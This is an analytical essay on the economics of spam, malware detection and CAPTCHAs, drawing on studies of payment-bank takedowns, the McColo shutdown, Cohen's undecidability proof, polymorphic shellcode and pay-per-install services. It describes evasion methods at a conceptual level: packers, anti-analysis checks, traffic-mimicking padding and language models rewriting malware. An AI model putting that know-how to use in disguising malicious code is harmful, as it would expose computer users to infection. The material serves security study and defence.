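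The same improvement in filtering can drive out one spammer and leave another profitable. If it halves the number of messages that reach readers, and sales fall in proportion, the commission drops from $3.93 to $1.97 per million. A spammer whose costs are $3 per million goes from a profit of 93 cents to a loss of $1.03 and has to stop. Storm's operators would still have earned about $875,000 a year. If they employed three programmers at $100,000 each, the commission would have covered the wages until delivery fell by 83%.

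Raising a filter's block rate from 99% to just 99.5% halves the spam that gets through. The spammer can try to compensate by doubling his volume, since sending costs him so little, but this has limits. Storm's pharmacy campaign was already mailing the same people repeatedly, with 348 million messages sent to 214 million different addresses.

With only 28 sales, chance matters. If sales arrive independently at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of sales is about 19 to 40, or $5.20 to $11.40 in revenue per million messages at the same average price. Even at the top of this range, the whole sale price would have covered only a seventh of what it cost to hire a spammer. The interval accounts only for chance, however, and Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to apply their rates elsewhere, since another product, botnet or month could have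 given very different results.

### Three banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the whole chain of businesses that a spam sale depends on, from the link in the message to the parcel at the door. In one example, the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a shop with a Russian domain name, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. A server in Turkey took the card details, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later the order arrived from a supplier in Chennai.

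Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. They focused on drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, which accounted for 365 million of the links and 69,002 domains. They identified only 45 sellers behind all of these, most of them affiliate programs. An affiliate program runs the shops, takes the payments, arranges delivery and pays independent spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

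Levchenko and colleagues tried to place 120 orders with these sellers to find out which banks handled the money, and the card issuer gave them records for the 76 orders that banks authorized. Only 13 banks had handled the sellers' side of these payments, and three of them served the sellers advertised in over 95% of the spam. This is a share of spam rather than sales, because the researchers could not see how much each seller sold.

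The banks were a good target because payments were concentrated among them and sellers could not easily replace them. Few banks were willing to take such customers, and opening an account took days or weeks. Banks also held back part of a seller's revenue as security, which he could lose if they closed the account. Domain registration was concentrated too, with a single Russian company registering almost 40% of the domains, but there were about 900 accredited registrars, and a new domain from another one cost less than a dollar.

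Shutting down a component hurts a seller more when it takes longer to replace. If a component works for *L* days before defenders shut it down, and the seller needs *R* days to replace it, he can do business for a fraction *L*/(*L* + *R*) of the time. With a domain that lasts one day and takes ten minutes to replace, he can do business 99% of the time. If he depends on a bank account that lasts 30 days and takes two weeks to replace, that falls to 68%, or to 33% if defenders get the account closed after a week.

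During the gaps, *V* is zero for every message that leads to the shop, however it is worded and whichever filter it gets past. Rewriting the messages doesn't help the spammer, because they all depend on the shop's bank account. A seller can protect himself by opening accounts at several banks in advance, but this costs money and uses up some of the few banks willing to accept him.

### What happened when accounts closed

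When Levchenko and colleagues published their results, hardly anyone had tried this. Within a year, Visa had tightened its rules for high-risk merchants, and owners of drug and software brands had begun placing test orders with the shops. Each order revealed which bank took the payment. The brand owner could then complain to the card network, which pressured the bank.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs through this period. They tried to buy something 676 times over two years, succeeding 429 times, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. They then looked at merchant accounts that had dropped out of use, and at what happened when they next ordered from the same seller.

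| Next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further successful order | 21% | 18% |

Complaints evidently forced sellers to change banks but did much less to stop them selling. Of the accounts with complaints, 21% had no successful order afterwards, compared with 18% of those without, a difference well within what chance could produce. The results differed between the two trades, though. Among software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints had no successful order afterwards, compared with 8 of the 44 without. Among drug sellers, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so failures were if anything rarer after a complaint.

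These numbers are too small to prove much alone, but other evidence about software supports the same conclusion. In November 2011 one large software company began complaining about every seller it could find and every new account they opened. Order refusals rose sharply. One affiliate program told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the programs selling counterfeit software had closed, but two had kept their accounts by removing that company's products from their shops, which left the company no grounds for complaint.

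The drug sellers were larger and more profitable, and brand owners pursued them less thoroughly. Most stayed in business, but their costs rose. A seller who had to change banks often forfeited money the old bank was holding back, sometimes more than $1 million. To keep out test orders, some began asking new customers for a scan of their driving licence or a prescription. One spammer complained that only about a tenth of his orders were now going through. Others disguised what they sold by using false category codes for payments. About 90% of drug payments carried the correct code at the start of the study, but nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics, in the final two months. Banks tend to close such accounts as soon as they notice the false code, without waiting for a complaint.

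McCoy and colleagues saw only Visa payments, and sellers may have refused some orders because they recognized them as tests. Still, a brand owner could get an account closed within weeks for the price of a small purchase, and the seller lost far more. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found a similar effect on services that knock websites offline for a fee. Action against their payment accounts limited what these services could do and made accepting payments riskier.

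### The McColo shutdown

Defenders had earlier tried to remove a different shared component, the hosting company McColo. Criminals used servers rented from this Californian company to control six major botnets. On 11 November 2008, McColo's two internet providers disconnected it after the *Washington Post* showed them what its customers were doing. The infected computers lost contact with the servers that controlled them and stopped sending spam.

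Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70% after the shutdown. By January it had risen by 156%, which would put it at about 77% of its old level if Google measured the rise from the lowest point. Google reported that volume was back to its pre-shutdown level in the second half of March. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) put the first signs of recovery only two weeks after the shutdown and the full recovery at four months. If volume climbed steadily over those four months, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of normal spam.

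The 70% drop may overstate how much users gained. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. He confirmed the drop, but found that the spam caught by blacklists fell by more than the total did. Mail to nonexistent addresses, which the provider could reject unexamined, fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000. Much of the spam that disappeared was therefore the easiest kind to block.

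Hosting took longer to replace than a domain, but spammers could still replace it. They had gathered at McColo because it was convenient, and Levchenko and colleagues later counted thousands of other hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines that could do similar work.

### Did economics decide the contest?

Filters also make spam less profitable, because they lower *p* in the break-even condition, so it is trivially true that spammers gave up because profits fell. That explanation is only interesting if they gave up while plenty of their messages still worked. The counterfeit software sellers are the best example. Better filters would have hurt drug spam too, and a shortage of new tricks would have affected both trades, but it was the software trade that closed, after a determined company had attacked its bank accounts.

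It is less clear whether pressure on payments made spam as a whole less profitable. Spam's share of email fell to a five-year low in 2012, when that pressure was at its height, but providers were also improving their filters and sender checks in those years, so the timing does not show how much each contributed. The volume of spam is also a poor measure of its profits, because a spammer who earns less per message may send more to compensate. Earlier filters helped to increase the amount of spam in this way.

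Raising costs can shrink a market without closing it. Google (2015) reported that it had made fraudulent Google accounts 30 to 40% more expensive on the black market by studying how criminals registered them in bulk. A price rise of this size stops the buyers who were barely breaking even and reduces the other buyers' profits.

Spam was never very lucrative compared with the harm it did. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. This ratio of about 100 to 1 would be higher if it included the cost to other countries. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2012) reported that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1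 billion on spam prevention.

Ratios like these make it worthwhile for society to spend far more on stopping a spammer than he earns. But cutting his revenue by a dollar would not save society a hundred dollars, because much of the cost of spam is for filters and staff that mail providers have to keep paying for as long as spam could come back.

### Where the criminals went

If spammers moved to other crimes, making spam less profitable reduced crime by less than it reduced spam. Business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a bank transfer, shows why they might have moved. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 recorded 21,442 complaints and losses of $2.77 billion from this fraud, or about $129,000 per complaint, whereas a pharmacy spammer earned $49 from a sale. At $129,000 per success, a fraudster can spend $100 researching each victim and break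 even if one attempt in 1,290 works.

The fraudster also avoids the bottleneck that hurt the shops, because he needs someone to receive the transfer but not a merchant account with a card network. Ransomware criminals, who lock a victim's files until he pays, avoid it by demanding cryptocurrency, which they can do because the victim can't go to another seller. When counterfeit software sellers lost their card payments, some tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success, because customers who found the payment method inconvenient could shop elsewhere.

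In the same report, the FBI put losses from all internet crime at $16.6 billion. It attributed only $70 million of this to phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords and card numbers, and $12.5 million to ransomware. Both figures certainly understate the harm, because a stolen password often leads to a loss that the FBI counts under another heading, and the ransomware figure leaves out lost business and the many victims who never report.

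None of this shows that the spammers themselves moved to other crimes. Anderson and colleagues repeated their study in 2019, in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, and found that business email fraud and cryptocurrency crime had become significant, while many older patterns were fairly stable. The new crimes would probably have grown anyway as more business moved online, and business email fraud depends more on impersonating people convincingly than on running a botnet. Botnet operators could switch more easily, because by 2010 many were already renting out their machines and could take on customers who committed other crimes. To measure displacement properly, researchers would have to follow particular groups before and after they lost their bank accounts. *Priceless* did this for sellers who kept trading, but did not establish what happened to those who closed.

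## Why could antivirus signatures never cover all malware?

Before a botnet could send spam, its operators had to get their program onto other people's computers and keep it there despite antivirus software. The signatures that early scanners relied on could never cover all malware, partly because changing a file takes almost no effort and partly because of a 1984 mathematical result by the computer scientist Fred Cohen. Malware could still be detected, but these two obstacles led antivirus companies to rely less on what a file looks like and more on what it does and how many people already have it.

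### Signatures and disguises

The simplest signature is a hash, a short number computed from every byte of a file. Changing one byte gives a different hash, so each hash identifies a single file. A more useful signature is a sequence of bytes from the malicious program, which still matches if the attacker changes something elsewhere in the file. The analyst has to find a sequence that every copy contains and that legitimate programs don't.

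Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, illustrated signature scanning and its weakness with a virus that put the line "1234567" at the start of every program it infected. A scanner that refuses to run programs starting with that line stops this virus completely. If the attacker changes the line to "123456", the scanner no longer recognises the virus.

Criminals automated such changes with packers. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores it in memory when somebody runs the file. Encrypting the same program with a new key changes almost every byte of the file. The routine must stay readable because the computer runs it first, so a scanner can look for the routine instead.

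Polymorphic malware also varies this routine, by reordering its steps, replacing instructions with equivalent ones or adding instructions that do nothing. Varying a few dozen bytes is much easier than metamorphism, which rewrites the whole program. Scanners can't block every packed file, because makers of legitimate software also use packers to make their programs smaller or harder to copy.

### Cohen's contradiction

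A virus, as Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined it, is a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It accepts any program, always finishes, and answers either "virus" or "not a virus" without ever making a mistake. Cohen's argument constructs a program that D must get wrong:

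1. An attacker writes a program, CV, that contains a copy of D.
2. When CV starts, it runs D on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D has made a mistake.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D has again made a mistake.

D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable, meaning no program can solve it correctly for every input.

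Cohen argued that watching programs' behaviour does not avoid the problem. His example was a compiler, a program that turns the code programmers write into something a computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, but it does this only when given the right input. To predict this, a detector has to analyse the input, which is itself a program.

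The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program, and it sets no limit on how rare the mistakes can be. Programs like CV might make up a negligible share of the files a scanner checks. A detector can also catch every virus if its owner accepts enough false positives. A scanner that blocks everything would do this, but a more useful one would block only the programs it cannot show to be safe. It would wrongly label CV a virus, but this would do no harm, because CV would then infect nothing and nobody needs it. Cohen suggested accepting some false positives and some misses to detect many viruses.

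Detection also depends on who moves last. The attacker builds CV around one particular detector, so a defender who has seen CV can write another detector that recognises it. The attacker can then build a new program around that one. As Cohen put it, any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, and any particular scheme can be evaded by some virus. The theorem is therefore compatible with defenders catching nearly everything within a day, and also with their catching very little.

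Cohen's definition of a virus requires copying but not harm. One virus he described asks for permission and compresses the programs it infects to save disk space. A program that steals passwords without copying itself isn't a virus by this definition, but the same contradiction arises if CV steals a password in step 4 instead of infecting something. Even a detector that could predict everything a program would do would have to decide which actions are legitimate, because programs also delete files and send data over the internet when their users want them to.

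### How varied are the disguises?

Undecidability leaves open whether the disguises attackers actually use are varied enough to defeat signatures. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues tried to measure this for shellcode, a small piece of machine code that an attacker inserts into a running program through a flaw. Polymorphic shellcode arrives encrypted, with an unencrypted decoder typically 30 to 50 bytes long. Song and colleagues studied the decoder because it is the part attackers have the least freedom to disguise.

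They took six publicly available engines for disguising shellcode and used each to encrypt the same code 10,000 times. They then scored the variety of the decoders as

score = *S* × *D* × (1 − *k*/*n*),

where *S* measures how widely the bytes vary across all the decoders, *D* is the average difference between two decoders, *k* is the number of bytes that never change and *n* is the length. To calculate *D*, they first rotated one decoder to line up with the other as well as possible, so that merely moving the same instructions along would not count as variety. Finally, they divided each score by the score for random bytes.

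The two weakest engines scored 0.07 and 0.09, and images of their output showed long stretches identical in every decoder. The strongest, ADMmutate, scored 0.91, close to random noise. CLET scored 0.63, but all its decoders contained the same nine bytes, so a scanner could recognise them with a single signature. The score therefore measures variety and does not reliably indicate how hard an engine's output is to detect.

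ADMmutate also left a constant sequence, but Song and colleagues considered its four bytes too short to use. Shorter sequences are more likely to turn up by chance. A gigabit connection carries up to 125 million bytes a second. If these were random, a given four-byte sequence would turn up about every 34 seconds, and a given nine-byte sequence about once in 1.2 million years. Real traffic isn't random, so an analyst still has to check that the sequence is rare in practice.

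Song and colleagues then searched beyond existing engines for any ten-byte string that behaves like a decoder by repeatedly modifying memory close to itself. There are 2⁸⁰ strings of this length, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is far too many to test. They started with roughly 45,000 strings from existing tools. A program altered and recombined these, ran each result in a monitored environment and kept the ones that modified enough memory. After several weeks it had found about two million different strings, and the rate of discovery showed no sign of falling. Their byte values were spread over almost the whole possible range and had no distinctive pattern.

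"On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode" concluded that polymorphic shellcode, attack code that changes its form between copies, is too varied to describe with signatures or known statistical methods. The paper estimated that covering 30-byte decoders, the routines that unpack such code, could take on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures. It concluded that defenders would do better to model normal traffic and treat departures as suspicious.

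The experiment supports the claim about signatures better than it supports any claim about an endless supply of new ideas. Two million is a tiny sample of the possible strings, about one in 6 × 10¹⁷. Even if only one string in a trillion worked, there would be more than a trillion working strings, and finding two million would hardly reduce the number left. Many of the two million may also be trivial variations on each other. If two of the ten bytes make no difference to what the code does, one working string gives 65,536. The figure of 2²⁴⁰ counts every possible 30-byte string, whether or not it is a decoder, and assumes that each needs its own signature. But a signature that ignores irrelevant bytes can cover a great many strings. The ten-byte strings also did not have to decrypt a payload correctly, as a real decoder must.

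A longer version of the paper, *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2009), revised the engines' scores slightly and called the measure an approximation at best. It also stressed that network monitors need a very low false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a monitor that checks every packet on a fast network would raise hundreds of false alerts a second.

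That limit also affects their own proposal, because a model of normal traffic has to tolerate some variation, and an attacker can try to stay within it. In a simulation for the 2007 paper, adding about 200 bytes of padding was enough to make the shellcode's mixture of bytes resemble the target traffic, provided that the attacker knew what that traffic looked like. According to the longer paper, an attacker can often learn this by sending ordinary requests to the target and studying the replies.

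### Running the code to see what it does

The program that collected the two million strings recognised every one of them by running them and checking what they did to memory. *Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2006) describes a detector built on the same principle. The detector runs incoming network data as if it were a program, using an emulator (a simulated processor) so that the data can do no damage.

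The detector does not know where an attack might begin, so it starts a separate run from each position in the data, except some that it can safely skip. Ordinary data makes no sense as a program and usually soon produces an illegal instruction. A decoder keeps running. However its author disguises it, it must find its own location in memory, which the attacker can't know in advance, and read the encrypted bytes that follow it. The detector raises an alarm if the code finds its own location and then reads from enough different places in the incoming data.

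Polychronakis and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment. In two million streams of random data, no run that passed the location test made more than 6 such reads. The shellcodes they tested made at least 32, so any threshold from 7 to 31 would have separated the two groups. They chose 19. An earlier version of the rule, which did not check whether the code used its location, would have raised 81 false alarms on the same random data at a threshold of 7.

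In testing, ten engines each produced 1,000 disguised copies of a shellcode, and the emulator decrypted all of them correctly. It also detected every attack when the engines were combined with three real software flaws. These are good results against existing tools, but nobody had designed those tools to defeat this detector.

Polychronakis and colleagues listed several ways an adaptive attacker could evade detection. He could leave his code unencrypted, so that there would be no decoder to catch, or make it depend on something in the victim's memory that the emulator doesn't have. He could also put a long loop before the decoder, because the emulator has to stop each run eventually. They found a limit of about 2,000 instructions to be a reasonable compromise, and a long loop would use that up. But code that depends on a particular victim's memory tends to fail on other versions of the same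 software, and unencrypted code is hard to write because many programs reject or cut off input that contains certain byte values.

Antivirus companies apply the same idea to whole files. They run a suspicious file in an emulator first, or let it run on the customer's machine and stop it if it starts behaving like malware, for example by encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute. Attackers responded by making their programs check whether they are being observed. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) reports that some packers add code that looks for the debugging tools and virtual machines that analysts commonly use. A program that does nothing harmful when it finds one resembles Cohen's CV, but it needs only a good guess about whether it is being observed. Defenders can make that guess harder by making the test environment resemble an ordinary computer.

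### Judging a file by its history

A packer can change what a file looks like, but it can't make the file old or common. Antivirus companies therefore collect reports from their customers' machines. When a customer opens an unfamiliar file, the scanner sends its hash to the company's servers, which return how many other customers have the file, when it first appeared and whether a known software maker signed it. If a criminal sends everybody the same file, analysts soon find it and the company can block it everywhere. If he makes a new file for each victim, each file is suspicious because no other customer has it.

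A file's reputation changes the prior odds that it is malicious, as a sender's record does in a spam filter. Suppose that a fifth of the files the company has never seen are malicious, so the odds for a new file are 1 to 4. For a program that a million people have used for a year, they might be 1 to 100,000. If either file then does something that is 40 times as common in malware as in legitimate software, the odds rise to 10 to 1 for the new file, which the scanner can block, but only to 1 to 2,500 for the familiar one, which it can leave alone.

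Reputation is not enough by itself, because new legitimate programs are also rare on the day they come out. If one new file in five is malicious, blocking every new file would stop four legitimate programs for each malicious one, and small software makers would suffer most. An attacker can also exploit a respectable company's reputation by stealing the key it uses to sign its software, much as spammers took over other people's email accounts.

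Looking files up on a server also reduces how long criminals can use each variant, though it doesn't make the signatures more complete. If customers download new signatures once a day, a malicious file can keep infecting people for up to a day after the company identifies it. With server lookups, the company can start blocking the file within minutes.

### Many files from few ideas

The best evidence on how much variety attackers used comes from *An Empirical Study of Real-world Polymorphic Code Injection Attacks*, by Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos. They analysed more than 1.2 million attacks that their emulator caught on three European research networks and a Greek educational network between March 2007 and October 2008. After extracting the decryption routine from each attack, they counted two routines as the same if they performed the same sequence of instructions, ignoring details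 such as the key. They found only 41 different routines, or one for about every 31,000 attacks.

The decrypted payloads were also repetitive. They fell into 41 types with seven purposes, most of which involved downloading and running a larger malicious program. Many attacks from the same malware family used the same routine and the same key, and their encrypted code differed only because the payload contained a different internet address or file name. A scanner that relied on hashes would have counted these as different files.

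The number of attacks was also a poor guide to the number of attackers. In the network that supplied nearly all the data, 143 infected machines had launched about 844,000 attacks, or roughly 5,900 each. The figure of 41 routines is probably too low, though, because the emulator could not record attacks that evaded it, including any written to defeat emulation.

More capable disguises were publicly available at the time, but Polychronakis and colleagues found no sign that any of the captured attacks had used them. This suggests that attackers were not running short of working disguises. Simple ones evidently still infected enough machines that attackers had little reason to adopt better ones. They had used very little of the variety that Song and colleagues had shown was possible.

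Counts of new malware files are misleading because repacking malware creates a new file without changing the underlying program. Caballero and colleagues collected more than a million malicious files between August 2010 and February 2011 from services that install malware for a fee. The files collected in August alone included 57 malware families, including many of the most widespread infections of the time.

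Better detection can increase the number of new malware files. If scanners force a criminal to repack his program twice a day instead of every 11 days, he produces 22 times as many files from the same program. A record number of new files may therefore mean that each file is becoming useless sooner. An analyst who wanted to estimate how many new ideas attackers have would need to group the files by what they do and how they avoid detection, then count the groups that existing defences failed to recognise.

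### The price of staying undetected

Caballero and colleagues studied services called pay-per-install. A criminal who wants to infect computers gives the service his program and pays for a certain number of installations. The service often pays other criminals, its affiliates, to get a small program called a downloader onto victims' machines. The downloader then fetches and runs the customers' programs. At least 12 of the 20 most common malware families on a security company's 2010 list spread through these services.

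A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and Britain, and only $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. Someone who had lost a botnet of 100,000 machines could therefore replace it for $700 to $18,000. Caballero and colleagues observed that criminals could afford to rebuild at these prices after a shutdown.

Customers usually had to disguise their own programs from antivirus software, while the service disguised the downloader. Both used packers sold by other people, who made evasion a separate trade. The services tested their downloaders to check that antivirus software did not recognise them, but they told customers and affiliates not to test files with free online scanners, because those scanners often passed the files on to antivirus companies. Testing a new disguise on a scanner that queries its maker's servers carries a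 similar risk, since the test may reveal the disguise to the maker.

Customers repacked their programs every 11 days on average, and some did so up to twice a day. These intervals roughly indicate how long a variant remained useful, but they don't measure how long scanners took to detect it. Some customers may have repacked on a fixed schedule before anyone noticed the file, and others may have kept using a file that many scanners already blocked.

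Faster detection hurts a criminal more when his other costs are low. Suppose repacking costs $20 and he buys 1,000 installations a day at 15 cents each. Repacking every 11 days adds 0.2 cents to each installation's cost, and repacking twice a day adds 4 cents, so his total cost rises by about a quarter. If he buys only the cheapest installations, at 0.75 cents each, the same change makes his total cost about five times as high. He could reduce the extra cost by buying more installations for each new file, but this would give antivirus companies more chances to find the file.

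Detecting malware after infection also helps, because it limits how much the attacker can earn from the machine. An attacker who pays 15 cents to have a machine infected and earns 2 cents a day from it needs to keep it for seven and a half days to break even. If a scanner removes the malware after five days, he loses money even if the original disguise worked every time. In the break-even condition, the disguise affects the chance of success, *p*, and the time before removal affects the value of a success, *V*.

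Criminals also put each other's malware at risk of removal. The services sold access to the same machine several times, and each additional program made the owner more likely to notice a problem and clean the machine. Affiliates still had an incentive to install as many programs as possible, because they were paid for each one.

Some companies had less need for disguise because they sold programs that were not plainly malicious. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* examined four large networks that mostly installed programs that inserted advertisements, changed browser settings or supposedly cleaned up the computer. The programs' developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation, and the networks were behind more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware. Analyzing the code more accurately would not settle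 whether to block such programs, because the dispute is over what the user agreed to.

### Malware that a language model rewrites

Language models could disguise malware in more varied ways than packers do. A packer usually leaves the original program intact inside the file, so the program becomes visible again when it runs. A model can rewrite the program itself, with different functions and a different structure but the same purpose. This would make metamorphism much less laborious, and signatures taken from the unpacked program would also stop working.

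The rewritten program would still have to steal the passwords or encrypt the documents, and would still be a file that nobody had seen before. Behavioural detection and reputation would therefore weaken less than signatures, unless the model also found less conspicuous ways to do the same harm. Somebody would also have to check that each new version works, whereas a packer preserves the original program automatically.

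A laboratory demonstration can show that a model can rewrite malware so that a given scanner misses it. This is weak evidence that criminals will do so, as the unused engines of 2007 and 2008 illustrate. The result also depends on how the scanner is set up. If the researchers disconnect it from its maker's servers and never run the file, they are mainly testing its signatures, which packers already defeat easily.

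Evidence of real use has to come from attacks that defenders have captured. A finished program may contain no trace of how its author wrote it, and, as with machine-written spam, the collection leaves out whatever got past the defences. Use is easiest to observe when malware contacts a language model while running, because an analyst can see the request. But the request also gives the defender something new to block, and the provider of a hosted model can close the account.

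## What happened when machines learned to solve CAPTCHAs?

Spam filters and virus scanners have to recognise whatever attackers invent. A CAPTCHA reverses these roles, because the website invents the puzzle and the attacker has to solve it. This favoured websites for about a decade. But they could use only puzzles that people find easy and programs find hard, and as machine vision improved, fewer puzzles met both conditions.

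### The original bet

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted for their own universities thousands of times. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) used this poll to show why websites needed to tell people from programs, and proposed a method that used the logic of cryptography.

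Cryptographers assume that nobody can solve a mathematical problem quickly, then show that breaking their cipher would require solving it. Von Ahn and colleagues applied the same reasoning to CAPTCHAs, but replaced the mathematical problem with an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence, such as reading distorted words. By their definition, at least a share α of people must pass a CAPTCHA with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must be usable to solve the hard problem. The attacker may know how the test works, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle.

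Von Ahn and colleagues described CAPTCHAs as a win-win, because either a CAPTCHA holds and websites have a working defence, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. But they counted a problem as "hard" as long as researchers agreed that nobody yet knew how to solve it, and they acknowledged that many of those researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually.

They thought this was acceptable for websites. A visitor has to answer within a short time, so a program written next year can't be used on today's test, and a website can switch to a different problem once somebody solves the old one. But the website can't make the same problem harder at will, the way a cryptographer can by using longer numbers. The nearest substitute is to make visitors pass more than once. If people pass 90% of the time and programs 10%, requiring two passes in a row lets through 81% of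 people and 1% of programs.

Repeating the test works less well as programs improve. The number of rounds needed to reliably tell people from programs can grow in proportion to 1/(β − η)², where β − η is the gap between their success rates. If that gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 10, a website may need 64 times as many rounds. If the gap closes, no number of rounds is enough.

### How programs learned to read

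Yahoo used a CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy, which showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), broke it with general methods for finding known shapes in a busy picture. Their faster method guessed where letters might be, combined the guesses into strings and kept only those that spelled one of EZ-Gimpy's 561 words. It read 158 of 191 test images correctly, or 83%. A slower method that compared whole words read 92% correctly. On the harder Gimpy, where the visitor has to name three of about seven overlapping words, the slower method succeeded 33% of the time.

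*Up to the Challenge* reports that Manuel Blum, one of the CAPTCHA's inventors, was grateful, particularly because the technique was so general. Yahoo's Udi Manber could admire it as a former professor, but added that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". A year later, Moy et al. solved EZ-Gimpy 99% of the time and a four-letter version 78% of the time (*Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*). Yahoo introduced a new CAPTCHA in August 2004.

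Replacing a broken puzzle worked for several years. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) found this in *Re: CAPTCHAs* when they tested two solving programs. The first was Xrumer, a $540 tool for posting advertisements on web forums. Its October 2008 version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major forum packages. The packages' developers changed their puzzles, and by 2010 Xrumer could solve the current CAPTCHA of only one package. Xrumer's author had meanwhile connected it to services that paid people to type the answers.

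The second program attacked reCAPTCHA, which many websites used. It solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009. People solved 75 to 90%. News of the program appeared in December 2009, and by late January reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again.

A low success rate handicaps a CAPTCHA solver even though a failed attempt costs almost nothing. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failures, and websites could detect a solver from a sudden change in the share of correct answers. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a solver that costs $10,000 to write must produce 20 million correct answers before it becomes cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand. At 30% accuracy that takes more than 65 million attempts, and the website would probably have changed its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service, whom the researchers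 call Mr. E, had tried software and considered it "a big waste of time".

In 2010 it was reasonable to conclude that careful websites had largely defeated automated CAPTCHA solvers. By 2014, however, automated tools were reading distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023).

### The defender's shrinking stock

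A website can generate any number of distorted words, just as the author of polymorphic malware can generate any number of files. Early solvers handled only one style of distortion, so websites could defeat them by changing the style. A program that reads almost any distorted text defeats every style at once, much as a spam filter stops every variant of an advertisement by blocking the shop they all link to. The website then needs a different kind of task, and there are far fewer kinds of task than ways to distort text.

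CAPTCHA designers had fewer and fewer tests to choose from, whereas in spam and malware the question was whether attackers would run out of working attacks. Each advance in machine vision permanently ruled out a group of possible tests, because attackers could keep using the new ability, and human abilities did not improve enough to make new tests possible.

Providers moved on to photographs, asking visitors to pick out the buses or crosswalks. This helped at first because attackers had to retrain their software for each new kind of object, as Jin, Huang and colleagues point out in *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023). Searles and colleagues later compared their own measurements of human performance with the best results other researchers had published for programs.

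| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: correct | Programs: seconds | Programs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Choosing pictures (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Choosing pictures (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Moving a slider (Geetest) | 28–30 | unknown | 5.3 | 96% |
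| Turning or choosing an object (Arkose) | 18–42 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Searles and colleagues took this to suggest that programs can beat people in both speed and accuracy on all these types. That is somewhat too strong, because they had no result for programs on the Arkose puzzles, and on reCAPTCHA's pictures the program was only about as fast as people. The figures for distorted text also make people look less accurate than they are, because an answer counted as correct only if two participants agreed on it, including on capital letters. Ignoring capitals raises people's accuracy from 50–84% to 73–93%. The results for programs also came from separate studies, which may have used different versions of the puzzles.

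Even so, the gap between people's and programs' pass rates that von Ahn and colleagues relied on had closed or reversed wherever both rates were available. At the pass rates for reCAPTCHA's pictures, requiring two passes in a row would let through 72% of programs and only 66% of people.

Jin and colleagues found signs that software solving had become a viable business too. They bought answers from five services, sending each a puzzle of each type every five minutes for a day. Four of the services advertised human workers. The fifth, CapSolver, said it used only software, and its fast, regular response times supported the claim. It solved more than 80% of most puzzle types and charged $0.60 per thousand for hCaptcha, while the others charged $1.79 to $2.99. In 2010, people had been cheaper than software. The test may have overstated all the services' success, though, because most of the puzzles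 came from a demonstration page run by one of the solving companies, where a CAPTCHA provider has little reason to suspect visitors.

In 2023, the most promising new puzzles for telling people from machines were Arkose's, which require some spatial reasoning. CapSolver and two of the human services failed every time on the Arkose puzzles that guarded registration for Outlook, Microsoft's email service. But the other two services could solve them, and the puzzles were slow for ordinary users, who needed 35 to 43 seconds on average to choose the correctly oriented object.

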